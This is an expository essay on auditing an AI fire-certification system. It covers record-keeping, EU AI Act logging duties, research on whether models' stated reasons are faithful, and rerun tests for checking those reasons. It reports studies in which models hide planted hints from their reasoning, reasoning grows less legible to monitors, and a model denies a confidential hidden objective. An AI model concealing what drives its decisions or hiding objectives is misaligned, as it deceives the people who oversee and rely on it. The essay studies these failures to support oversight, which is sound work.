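A hash cannot show that the reasons were true when they were recorded. In the letterhead case, the record would have a valid hash even though the stated reason was unfaithful. A forged maintenance log would also have a valid hash. Even a full proof that a particular model wrote a chain of thought would not show whether that text explains the verdict.

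A hash also doesn't show that the record is complete. If the body ran the system five times, got four refusals and one approval, and saved only the approval, the hash would still match the saved record. To prevent this, the body should number every run, and the provider should keep its own count, which the regulator can compare with the body's.

### Hidden reasoning, secrets and personal data

Several large providers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. The body then cannot save the full text, and examiners who already doubt whether reasoning text is faithful would have only a paraphrase of it. The body could require the provider by contract to keep the full text, supply its hash with the answer, and release the text to a regulator or court on request. It could also run a model with published weights itself. This would give it the full reasoning and control over versions,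 but the model might be worse at reading photographs.

Similarly, the fire regulator could protect trade secrets by inspecting the provider's hidden instructions without publishing them, much as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* allows with credit scores.

The photographs may show residents and the insides of their homes, and the maintenance logs name contractors. The body should blur faces before the system reads the photographs, because blurring them afterwards would alter the input so that it no longer matched the hash. The body can also hash each item separately, with its own random string, and then hash the list of hashes. A tenant could then receive the photograph of her stairwell door and check it against the certificate without seeing her neighbours' details. The body could also delete one item, and the others could still be checked.

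Storage needs are a weak reason for not keeping the record. If each file held 200 photographs of five megabytes each (both figures are invented), the files for 10,000 certificates a year would take up about ten terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The text would add very little.

### Access to retired models

Keeping an old model available costs much more than keeping files. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but suggests that Anthropic also arrange for somebody else to take over the weights if the company closes. The suggestion also applies to AI systems that issue building certificates, because a building can easily outlive a software company.

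Preserved weights are also of little use to a regulator who cannot run them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat website, and through its API on request. Anthropic does not promise this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Access through the chat website might not be enough for a rerun anyway, because the examiner needs to use the body's original instructions and settings with nothing added. The body should therefore negotiate access for disputes before it issues any certificates, or rerun its doubtful cases before the provider retires the model.

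### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but not enough to support questioning. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article specifies the minimum that logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, and even those logs need not include the system's reasons.

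According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation using a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A body that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them eight months before the fire. That period would be hard to defend as appropriate for a certificate that people rely on for years.

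These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep documents, though such an order cannot recover files already deleted.

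The duties probably would not apply to the fire system at all. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example of a high-risk system, because it has a direct safety function. A system that reads paperwork about an apartment building's alarms does not control anything, and the Act's list leaves it out here, as it does for the right to an explanation. The duties could well apply to arbitration systems.

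### A minimum record for one fire certificate

The body or its regulator will therefore have to set a standard. The body should keep the record for as long as anyone may rely on the certificate, and then until the time limit for legal claims has passed. The items below are a minimum for the invented case.

| Item in the record | Question it allows someone to ask |
|---|---|
| Inspector's report, photographs and maintenance records, as supplied and as the model received them | Could the system have seen that the stairwell door was wedged open? |
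| Standing instructions, with the name of whoever approved them | Did anyone tell the system to resolve doubts in favour of approval? |
| Dated model version, software and type of chip | Is this the system that decided, and which other buildings did it approve? |
| Pages retrieved from the fire standard | Did the system use the edition in force on that day? |
| Replies from databases and other tools | Did the recall list include these doors at the time? |
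| Temperature, other sampling settings and any random seed | Can an examiner repeat the decision exactly, and if not, why not? |
| Verdict and full reasoning text, or a note that the provider supplied only a summary | Do the reasons the system gives now match the ones it gave then? |
| A numbered list of every run on the building, with its result | Did the body discard a refusal before it got an approval? |
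| Hash of the record, with the date on which the regulator received it | Has anyone changed the record since the body issued the certificate? |

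## How far an AI system's account of its own reasons can be believed

If the regulator has the record, she can load the old file into the same model and ask why it passed the stairwell doors. The answer helps her only if it depends on what caused the decision, rather than just on what a good reason for passing doors usually sounds like. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own decisions in this way since the 1970s, and people did worse than most of us would expect.

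### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in a discount store. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked shoppers which pair was the best, and then asked why. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the pair on the far right. Position evidently affected their choices, but nobody mentioned it. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

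Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the process behind a choice, and report whatever they believe would generally influence someone in their place. In another experiment they discuss, students read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students rated her and said how much each detail had affected them. People who had not read the file guessed how much such details would affect a reader. Their guesses closely matched the students' reports, but those reports had little to do with the real effects, except for ratings of the applicant's intelligence.

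In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to swap in the rejected one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. In a later study the group secretly reversed statements in a survey on moral questions that participants had completed, and 53% of them argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed statement.

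The shoppers chose quickly, with little at stake, and had no good reason for their choice because the stockings were identical. The experiments also cast more doubt on people's accounts of what influenced their judgment than on their accounts of what they perceived. A fire inspector is probably reliable when she says that she pushed the door, and less reliable when she says that a charming caretaker did not influence her verdict.

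A language model's explanations are likely to go wrong in different ways from a person's. Because the model learned from text that people wrote, its explanations tend to sound human, but its decisions may depend on things that would hardly affect a person, such as a formatting tag. A forum that relies on its sense of what usually sways people may therefore look for the wrong causes. However, a model is much easier to check. Nobody can wipe a shopper's memory and have her choose among the same stockings in reverse order, but researchers can run the equivalent test on a model thousands of times.

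### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

In one common check, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was presumably one reason for the switch. The researchers then read the chains of thought and count how many acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using hints such as a supposed expert's opinion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the hints systematically changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned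 it, so the detail in an account did not show that it was complete.

Both of those models are now old. Young gave 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a hint in the prompt changed the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that in 69.7% of those cases the reasoning had depended on the hint and acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

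Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
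| Tags in the question list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how much depends on the definition. Reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently would pass a word search, even though it denies the influence that the experiment detected. The published figures give only weak support to Young's claim that the models' rankings stay stable whichever method is used. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the word search and seventh by the stricter judge.

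A single model's acknowledgment rate also varies widely between hints. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall, but only 16.7% of those about an earlier conversation. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor hint 24.2% of the time. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, but not deference to an expert or to their own earlier answers. The gap was even wider in another experiment that Young cites, on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

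A developer's report that its model acknowledges hints 85% of the time is therefore weak evidence that the model would acknowledge being influenced by a letterhead. Unlike a stolen answer key, which is obviously out of place, a letterhead belongs in the file and looks respectable. The planted hint it most resembles, if any, is probably the professor's opinion, which models acknowledged less often than most. But nobody has shown that models treat the two alike, and the certification body would have to plant letterheads in its own files to find out.

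The lowest rates may also be somewhat too low. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and the same input can produce different answers even at temperature zero. If a model switched to the hinted answer by chance, the hint had not influenced it, but the test would still count its reasoning as failing to acknowledge the hint. Such chance switches were probably not common, since just 186 of 5,976 answers moved to the target in the sixth condition, where Young only reordered the options. Even a hundred of them would matter among the 650 cases in the table's first row, though, and hardly at all among the 3,232 in the last.

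The final answer a model shows its user is a poorer source of information about its reasons than its chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young's description of this as systematic suppression seems too strong, since the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer and a short answer leaves out most things. But a certificate's stated reasons are also a short final text, so an examiner should ask for the chain of thought as well.

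Reasoning text can be useful without being faithful. A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour, needs only enough clues to raise suspicion, so some researchers defend reading the text despite its omissions. But the clues can disappear during training. When Anthropic's researchers rewarded models in a way that made them exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. In Young's tests, by contrast, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledged more hints than the older ones. A body that switches to a new version of its model can't assume either trend applies, so it should repeat the tests.

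### How labels and instructions change the reasons

Planting a hint tests whether an account leaves something out. Another test keeps the evidence fixed and checks whether the account changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran this second test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on models that judge other texts, which is close to what the fire system does with reports.

In most of the experiments, one model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither was really better. Five small judge models then chose between the paraphrases or declared a tie, and explained their verdicts in a few sentences. Only the labels varied. For instance, one text was attributed to a language model and the other to a traditional program.

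In one condition, the researchers showed a judge swapped labels, took its verdict and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the texts had not changed. Asking twice may explain some of these changes, since none of the five conditions tested this by repeating the question with the same labels. By contrast, when the researchers swapped the labels from the outset and did not correct them, judges who gave a direct verdict hardly moved towards the text that the labels favoured.

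The explanations changed even where the verdict did not. Two of the judges, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fairly often shifted their wording towards whatever the label suggested, while the other three rarely did. Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report values of 0.75 to 0.81. These values are hard to believe, because two completely unrelated explanations would score about 0.5 by their formula, and two short texts about the same summaries are unlikely to be less alike than that. Most of their later tests of direct verdicts also gave values below 0.2. It is safer to conclude that the judges rewrote their explanations than to rely on the reported amount of change.

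They also tried a remedy. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts. The software then locks the notes, and the judge must score the texts and reach its verdict from the notes alone. This reduced the revisions after the reveal to between 5% and 22%. Judges using locked notes also declared far more ties than judges who gave a direct verdict. Locking the notes still seems to have helped in itself, because judges who were merely told to consider the four criteria also declared many ties but revised 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

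Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. The difference between one judge's 78% and another's 85% may therefore be due to chance. The difference between 76% and 22% is unlikely to be, but the evidence comes from one task and from models with only seven to nine billion parameters.

The result matters in practice to the regulator, because she questions the system after learning that the building burned. If she mentions the fire, the system may well condemn the doors it once passed and give excellent reasons for doing so. She should get its account of the file before she mentions the fire. The body could also adopt the locked notes, and have its system record what each photograph shows before it proposes a verdict.

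The standing instructions matter at least as much as the labels. Nguyen and colleagues, who argue for treating rationales as an account, sorted their models' justifications by type. Without special instructions, 40% of the original Llama model's sampled justifications appealed to safety rules and another 40% to moral principles. After the model was trained on norm-breaking examples, 85% appealed to self-interest. When the trained model was instructed to be honest and fair, all of its justifications appealed to principle. When the original model was given the opposite instruction, 85% of its justifications appealed to self-interest, without further training.

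Each of these percentages rests on about 20 responses, so 85% means roughly 17. The effect also varied between models. Qwen's justifications remained mostly moral after the same training, and Pixtral's were often incoherent. Still, an examiner who adds "cite the fire standard" to the instructions before questioning the system should expect replies that cite the fire standard, whatever led to the approval. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the norm-breaking models stated their positions more explicitly than the others and followed them consistently. They point out that a bad decision is harder to contest when the account of it is clear and consistent.

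### What it would take for a model to introspect

An answer would be worth much more if the model could consult the process that produced its decision. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for this. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on the model's internal states and not just on what anyone could work out from the input. The students who read the job applicant's file seem to have failed this condition, because outsiders who had never seen the file gave much the same answers. The second is that the model must represent its internal states as its own, as well as use them.

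The best evidence for privileged access comes from experiments in which models report how heavily they weigh different factors. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The researchers gave each character secret, randomly drawn weights for five attributes. In an invented example with two attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, Samsa gives noise a weight of −2 and capacity a weight of 1. A machine with noise 0.5 and capacity 1 scores −1 + 1 = 0. A machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.8 scores −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, so he chooses the second.

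The training examples showed which machine the character chose but never the weights. Afterwards the researchers estimated the model's actual weights from its choices, asked it in a separate session to state its weights, and calculated the correlation between the stated and estimated weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Because the weights were random, the model could not achieve a high correlation by relying on common sense about washing machines.

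Early in training, the largest Qwen model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its choices and the secret weights. But the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices.

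Counting a certifier's mistakes does not show how accurately it reports its reasons. The early and late versions would have looked much alike in a trial of their decisions, but one described its weights fairly well and the other described them poorly. A body that intends to rely on both a system's certificates and its reasons must therefore test both.

Atkinson and colleagues found a likely cause inside the network. A language model passes text through a sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In the later version, the learned preferences were five or six layers earlier than in the first version. The researchers suspect that this let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use those preferences. When they trained only the early layers of a smaller model, its reports improved markedly.

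They then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that did not, and measured which components contributed to choosing and which to reporting. The two sets of components overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. In principle, an examiner could use such a measure to spot unreliable reports without knowing the right answer, but it has worked only on models built for the purpose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether present methods are adequate for the most serious failures.

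Singh and colleagues are sceptical of two other lines of evidence. In the first, researchers had sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups according to a model's internal activity. They then showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences. It did fairly well, so it seemed to be aware of its own activity. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial encoding of the words, before the model had processed them, and it matched or beat the model. When they arranged the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer predicted its group, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group.

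The second line comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In 2025 he inserted a pattern representing a concept into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. They sometimes did, and rarely claimed to when he had inserted nothing. Singh and colleagues could not obtain the version he had tested, so they ran a similar experiment on open models. They added trials in which they left the internal activity alone and only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular topic.

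Two models that had seemed to detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials as well. When the models were given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did about as well as guessing, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments fail to show that models can introspect, but they do not rule it out.

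Their criticism does not apply directly to the washing machines, because nobody could infer random weights from the question. Those reports probably meet the first condition. They are much less certain to meet the second, since a model may store the fact that Samsa dislikes noise and use it for both tasks without observing itself. This hardly matters for a certificate, because the regulator can use a report that depends reliably on what influenced the decision, whether or not anything in the model counts as self-awareness.

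The reported weights described how the model usually chose for Samsa, and the researchers compared them with a pattern across many choices. This matters because a fire system with the same ability might correctly report that it gives weight to a familiar letterhead, but be unable to identify whether the letterhead or the alarm test decided the outcome for a particular building. The general report would still be useful, because the body would know from it to visit the 400 buildings in the invented letterhead case.

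### Training reports to depend on the state they describe

If models don't reliably give accurate reports, developers might train them to. The obvious method is to reward reports that turn out to be correct, but a model can learn to guess the right answer without examining its own reasons. Similarly, a weather observer who writes down temperatures by looking at the calendar instead of the thermometer will be roughly right for most of the year. The error shows only when somebody heats the room around the thermometer and the observer's figure stays the same.

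In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced a value with another while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match, especially for values in later layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

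They then added replaced values to the training, where a report counted as correct only if it followed the replacement. This fixed most of the problem and also improved the reports of natural values on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali web pages. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out. Most of the results come from models with one or two billion internal numbers, and for neurons the report was a number from an added output, not a sentence. The activity of one neuron is also very different from the reasons for passing a door. For buyers, the more general lesson is that a developer who shows that a model's self-reports are usually right has not ruled out that they come from the calendar.

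Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) studied reports closer to those a regulator would want. They trained models to report whether removing a cue, such as a hint or a description of the user, would change their response. The correct answers were based on the model's behaviour before training. Training tends to change that behaviour, so some of these answers were out of date by the end.

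The trained model's reports nonetheless matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour from which it had learned. Where the two differed, its reports agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity at many points, and alterations that shifted its answer tended to shift its report in the same direction. This suggests that the answer and the report depend partly on the same internal processes.

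This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the reports fitted the old model better than the new one. So a developer might be able to train a certification system once to explain itself and then update it moderately without repeating that training, but after a large update its explanations could still describe the old version. In these experiments somebody also had to name the cue. An examiner who doesn't think to ask about the letterhead would therefore not learn about its effect from the model, even if the model could correctly predict what would happen without it.

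### Training a model to disclose what it was told to hide

A model may also have instructions to conceal its reasons. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small errors would make it disregard such instructions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model's first answer was false in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it truthfully said, when asked, whether that answer was correct.

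The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines even though other flights cost far less. The model was also told to keep the objective confidential. Without the training, it always denied having one. With the training, it disclosed the objective so consistently that the researchers could identify almost perfectly which runs had one, with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 without the training. It falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases.

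Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones worked best. Immediately asking what the secret objective was led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful were less effective than questions about hidden objectives.

After the training, the model still carried out its secret instructions, but it disclosed what they were, whether or not it had succeeded. The method also has a drawback for certification, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to give false answers as well as to admit to them. A certification body would want to be sure that the model did not continue to give false answers outside training.

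Suppose somebody at the certification body had told its system to resolve doubts in favour of approval and to keep quiet about it. A model with this training might well disclose the instruction to a tenant who had no access to the record. The regulator needs that disclosure less, because she can read the instruction in the file if the file is complete. A preference for a familiar letterhead is harder to uncover through such disclosure. It comes from training rather than from an instruction, whereas every hidden objective in these experiments was written in the prompt, where the model could read it.

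## How to test stated reasons by questioning and reruns

A preference for a familiar letterhead may never appear in a model's account of itself, but it will affect what the model decides when somebody changes the letterhead. A certification body that has kept its files can therefore use reruns to test the reasons on its certificates. The work has six steps:

1. Take the stated reasons from the record and turn each into a fact that somebody could change. "The building is well maintained" is too vague, but "the sprinklers passed a test within the last year" will do.
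2. Ask the system what it would have decided if that fact had been different.
3. Make the change in a copy of the file and run the copy in a fresh session, with the original model and instructions.
4. Do the same with facts that the reasons do not mention, such as the name of the company that manages the building.
5. Put the same questions to separate sessions that cannot see each other's answers.
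6. If the body has access to the model's internal activity, compare it with the answers.

The examiner should write down the system's prediction before the rerun, because a vague answer is easy to count as correct once the result is known. The rerun needs a fresh session because a model that can see its earlier approval may repeat it.

### Predicting a decision before rerunning it

Asking the system to predict its own decisions can help when the body can't run the changed file. Nobody can rerun every possible change to 10,000 files, and once the provider retires the model, nobody may be able to rerun any. If the system has a good record of predicting its own decisions, the regulator has some reason to believe it in those cases. When the body can just run the changed file, asking for a prediction may seem pointless, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) concede about their own prediction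 task in *Would this change your answer?*.

The question should be about the particular file, not the system's general habits. With one prompt in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model sees the exact case and predicts its own outcome. With another, it compares two situations and predicts in which of them it would be more likely to act. This comparison suits certificates because a system can predict whether a three-year-old sprinkler test would make approval less likely without estimating a probability.

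In an invented example, a system predicts that it would refuse certificates to all of 200 buildings if their sprinkler tests were three years old, but it refuses only 60 when rerun with that change. Its predictions were right for 30% of the buildings. Somebody who knew nothing about the system and guessed "approve" every time would have been right for 70%. To be useful, the predictions have to distinguish the 60 buildings the system refuses from the 140 it approves.

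Without special training, models do not seem very good at this. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports on models that were asked to alter a case to reverse their own decision. They could do it, but they changed far more than necessary, and no model made a change that was both effective and small. The fire system might similarly say that it would have refused a building with no sprinklers, no alarm and a blocked exit. That is surely true, but it does not help a regulator who wants to know about one door. The researchers also noticed that the models' predictions about themselves were often wrong, though they did not measure how often.

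Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

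After training on such experiments, models predicted the effects of new edits much better, even for prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker and more mixed results. An examiner may therefore learn more by asking whether a named change would have mattered than by asking why the system approved the building. Each investigation cost only one or two dollars, so a body that charges a fee for every certificate cannot cite expense as a reason to skip them.

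### Whether explanations help other people predict

A regulator might also use the system's explanation of its decision about one building to predict its decision about another. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. People and AI judges saw a model's answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They predicted better after reading the model's explanation. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker AI judge and 15 for the stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought.

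These gains probably overstate what the judges learned. Before seeing any explanation, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers also recorded how often judges guessed at all, so some of the improvement may come from explanations making them willing to guess. The models being explained, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, are also old.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later experiment, reported a different result for explanations written after the answer. An AI judge predicted three small models' answers to the second question in each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. Reading the model's chain of thought for the first question raised the judge's share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. A short justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to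 4 points, while a quotation of the sentence that had most influenced the answer, as measured by altering the passage, raised it by 10 to 17.

However, much of what the judge learned from the chain of thought was about the passage, not the model. One model's reasoning improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for its own. The fire system's reasoning might likewise draw a regulator's attention to a useful detail in the inspector's report without showing that the detail affected the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that explanations from every model evaluated helped to predict that model's behaviour, and argues that they contain information an outside observer could not obtain. That would make explanations worth collecting, but the regulator would still have to test the one she was given.

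### Rerunning 200 approvals

In the invented example, the body takes 200 approved buildings whose stated reasons cite a recent sprinkler test. Assume the fire standard treats this test as evidence to be weighed. If the standard required the test, every approval with an out-of-date one would be wrong, whatever the reasons. The examiner runs three versions of each file, once each.

| Version of the file | Approvals out of 200 | Share |
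|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 192 | 96% |
| Sprinkler test changed to three years old | 140 | 70% |
| Only the managing company's name changed | 168 | 84% |

The system originally approved all 200 buildings, so its eight refusals when rerun on the unchanged files are random variation. The examiner should therefore compare the changed files with the 96% approval rate from that rerun, not with the original 100%. From 96%, the approval rate falls by 26 points when the sprinkler test is old and by 12 points when the company has a different name.

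She can calculate approximate 95% intervals to see how far chance could have affected these figures. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n, where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n is 200. For the sprinkler test this is √(0.96 × 0.04/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7 points, so the interval runs from 19 to 33 points. The same calculation for the company's name gives an interval from 6 to 18 points. Both intervals are above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for either drop.

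But the same 200 buildings appear in every version, so the runs are not independent. A paired analysis compares each building with itself. Suppose that changing the company's name turned 27 approvals into refusals and three refusals into approvals, for the net loss of 24. The standard error is then √(27 + 3 − 24²/200)/200, or about 0.026, and the interval narrows to between 7 and 17 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 buildings whose verdicts changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 27 to three would be about one in 100,000. The paired analysis also identifies the 27 buildings, so the body can look for what they have in common and send inspectors.

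Running each version once is still a crude measurement for a single building. Karvonen and colleagues took 30 responses to every version of a prompt. If the examiner did this, she might find that one building's approvals fell from 29 to 2 while another's fell from 29 to 27. Residents who only care about their own building would learn much more from these results. Any conclusion about the system as a whole would still rest on 200 buildings, even with 6,000 responses to each version.

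### When an approval survives the change

The 140 buildings that the system still approves with an old sprinkler test are harder to interpret than the 60 it no longer approves. For those 140, the stated reason may be false, or it may be true but some other fact may also have been enough for approval. The system may also not have read the edit.

The examiner should first rule out the possibility that the system missed the edit. She can ask a fresh session to find the date of the sprinkler test in the changed file, and search the file for other copies of the date. If a photograph shows a tag on the sprinkler valve with this year's date, the system may have reasonably relied on the tag instead of the log. She can also make a cruder edit, recording that the sprinklers failed their test. If the system still approves nearly every time, it is probably ignoring this part of the file.

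She has to change two facts together to tell a false reason from one of several sufficient reasons. Suppose she suspects that a recent alarm test alone is enough for approval. She runs four versions of each of the 140 files, and the approvals might follow any of these invented patterns.

| Version of the file | Either test is enough | Only the alarm test matters | Neither test matters |
|---|---|---|---|
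| Both tests recent | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| Only the sprinkler test out of date | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Only the alarm test out of date | 135 | 21 | 135 |
| Both tests out of date | 17 | 19 | 134 |

If either test is enough, approvals fall sharply only when both are out of date. The sprinkler test is then a real reason for the approvals, and the certificate's fault is that it left out the alarm test. If only the alarm test matters, the age of the sprinkler test makes almost no difference whatever else the file contains, so the stated reason is false for these buildings. If neither test matters, the approvals depend on something else.

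The number of versions doubles with every fact added, so ten facts would need 1,024. It is usually quicker to make all the suspected facts unfavourable, check that the system refuses, and restore them one at a time. This shows whether any fact is enough by itself to reverse the refusal, though it can miss facts that do so only in combination.

### True reasons that do not help a refused applicant

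An owner whose building fails faces a similar problem, because several faults may each be enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V (2026) studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using seven sets of rules for computer access and American benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact barred it under the rules. A language model's explanation was that the assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

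Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 models, using seven sets of rules. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, citing a single correct one almost never told the applicant enough to reverse it. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was no better than guessing at predicting which explanations would help the applicant. AI judges had the same difficulty when asked about correctness, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

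Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the success rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 points. But success here meant only that *some* change to the facts mentioned would reverse the decision. When Arunkumar V applied three smaller models' advice literally, the applicant succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. Even the strongest commercial models, which did well overall, did worse when there were four or more independent reasons.

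In these tests, exact rules made the decision and the language model only explained it, so a program could calculate the right answer. The fire system makes its own decision, so the body has to use reruns instead. If an owner is told that replacing a door will be enough, the body should change the door in the file and check that the system then approves the building. It should also ask the system for all its reasons and whether each was enough by itself, both before an approval and after a refusal.

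### Facts that the reasons leave out

The managing company's name should not affect a fire certificate, and none of the system's stated reasons mention it. Testing only those reasons would not reveal the name's effect, so the examiner also needs a way to choose other facts to vary.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few of the cases, without seeing the decisions, and suggests facts that might affect them. The pipeline adds or removes each fact in hundreds of cases and applies McNemar's test to the decisions that change. It discards any fact that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of those decisions. The remaining facts influence the model's decisions, but the model usually leaves them out of its stated reasons.

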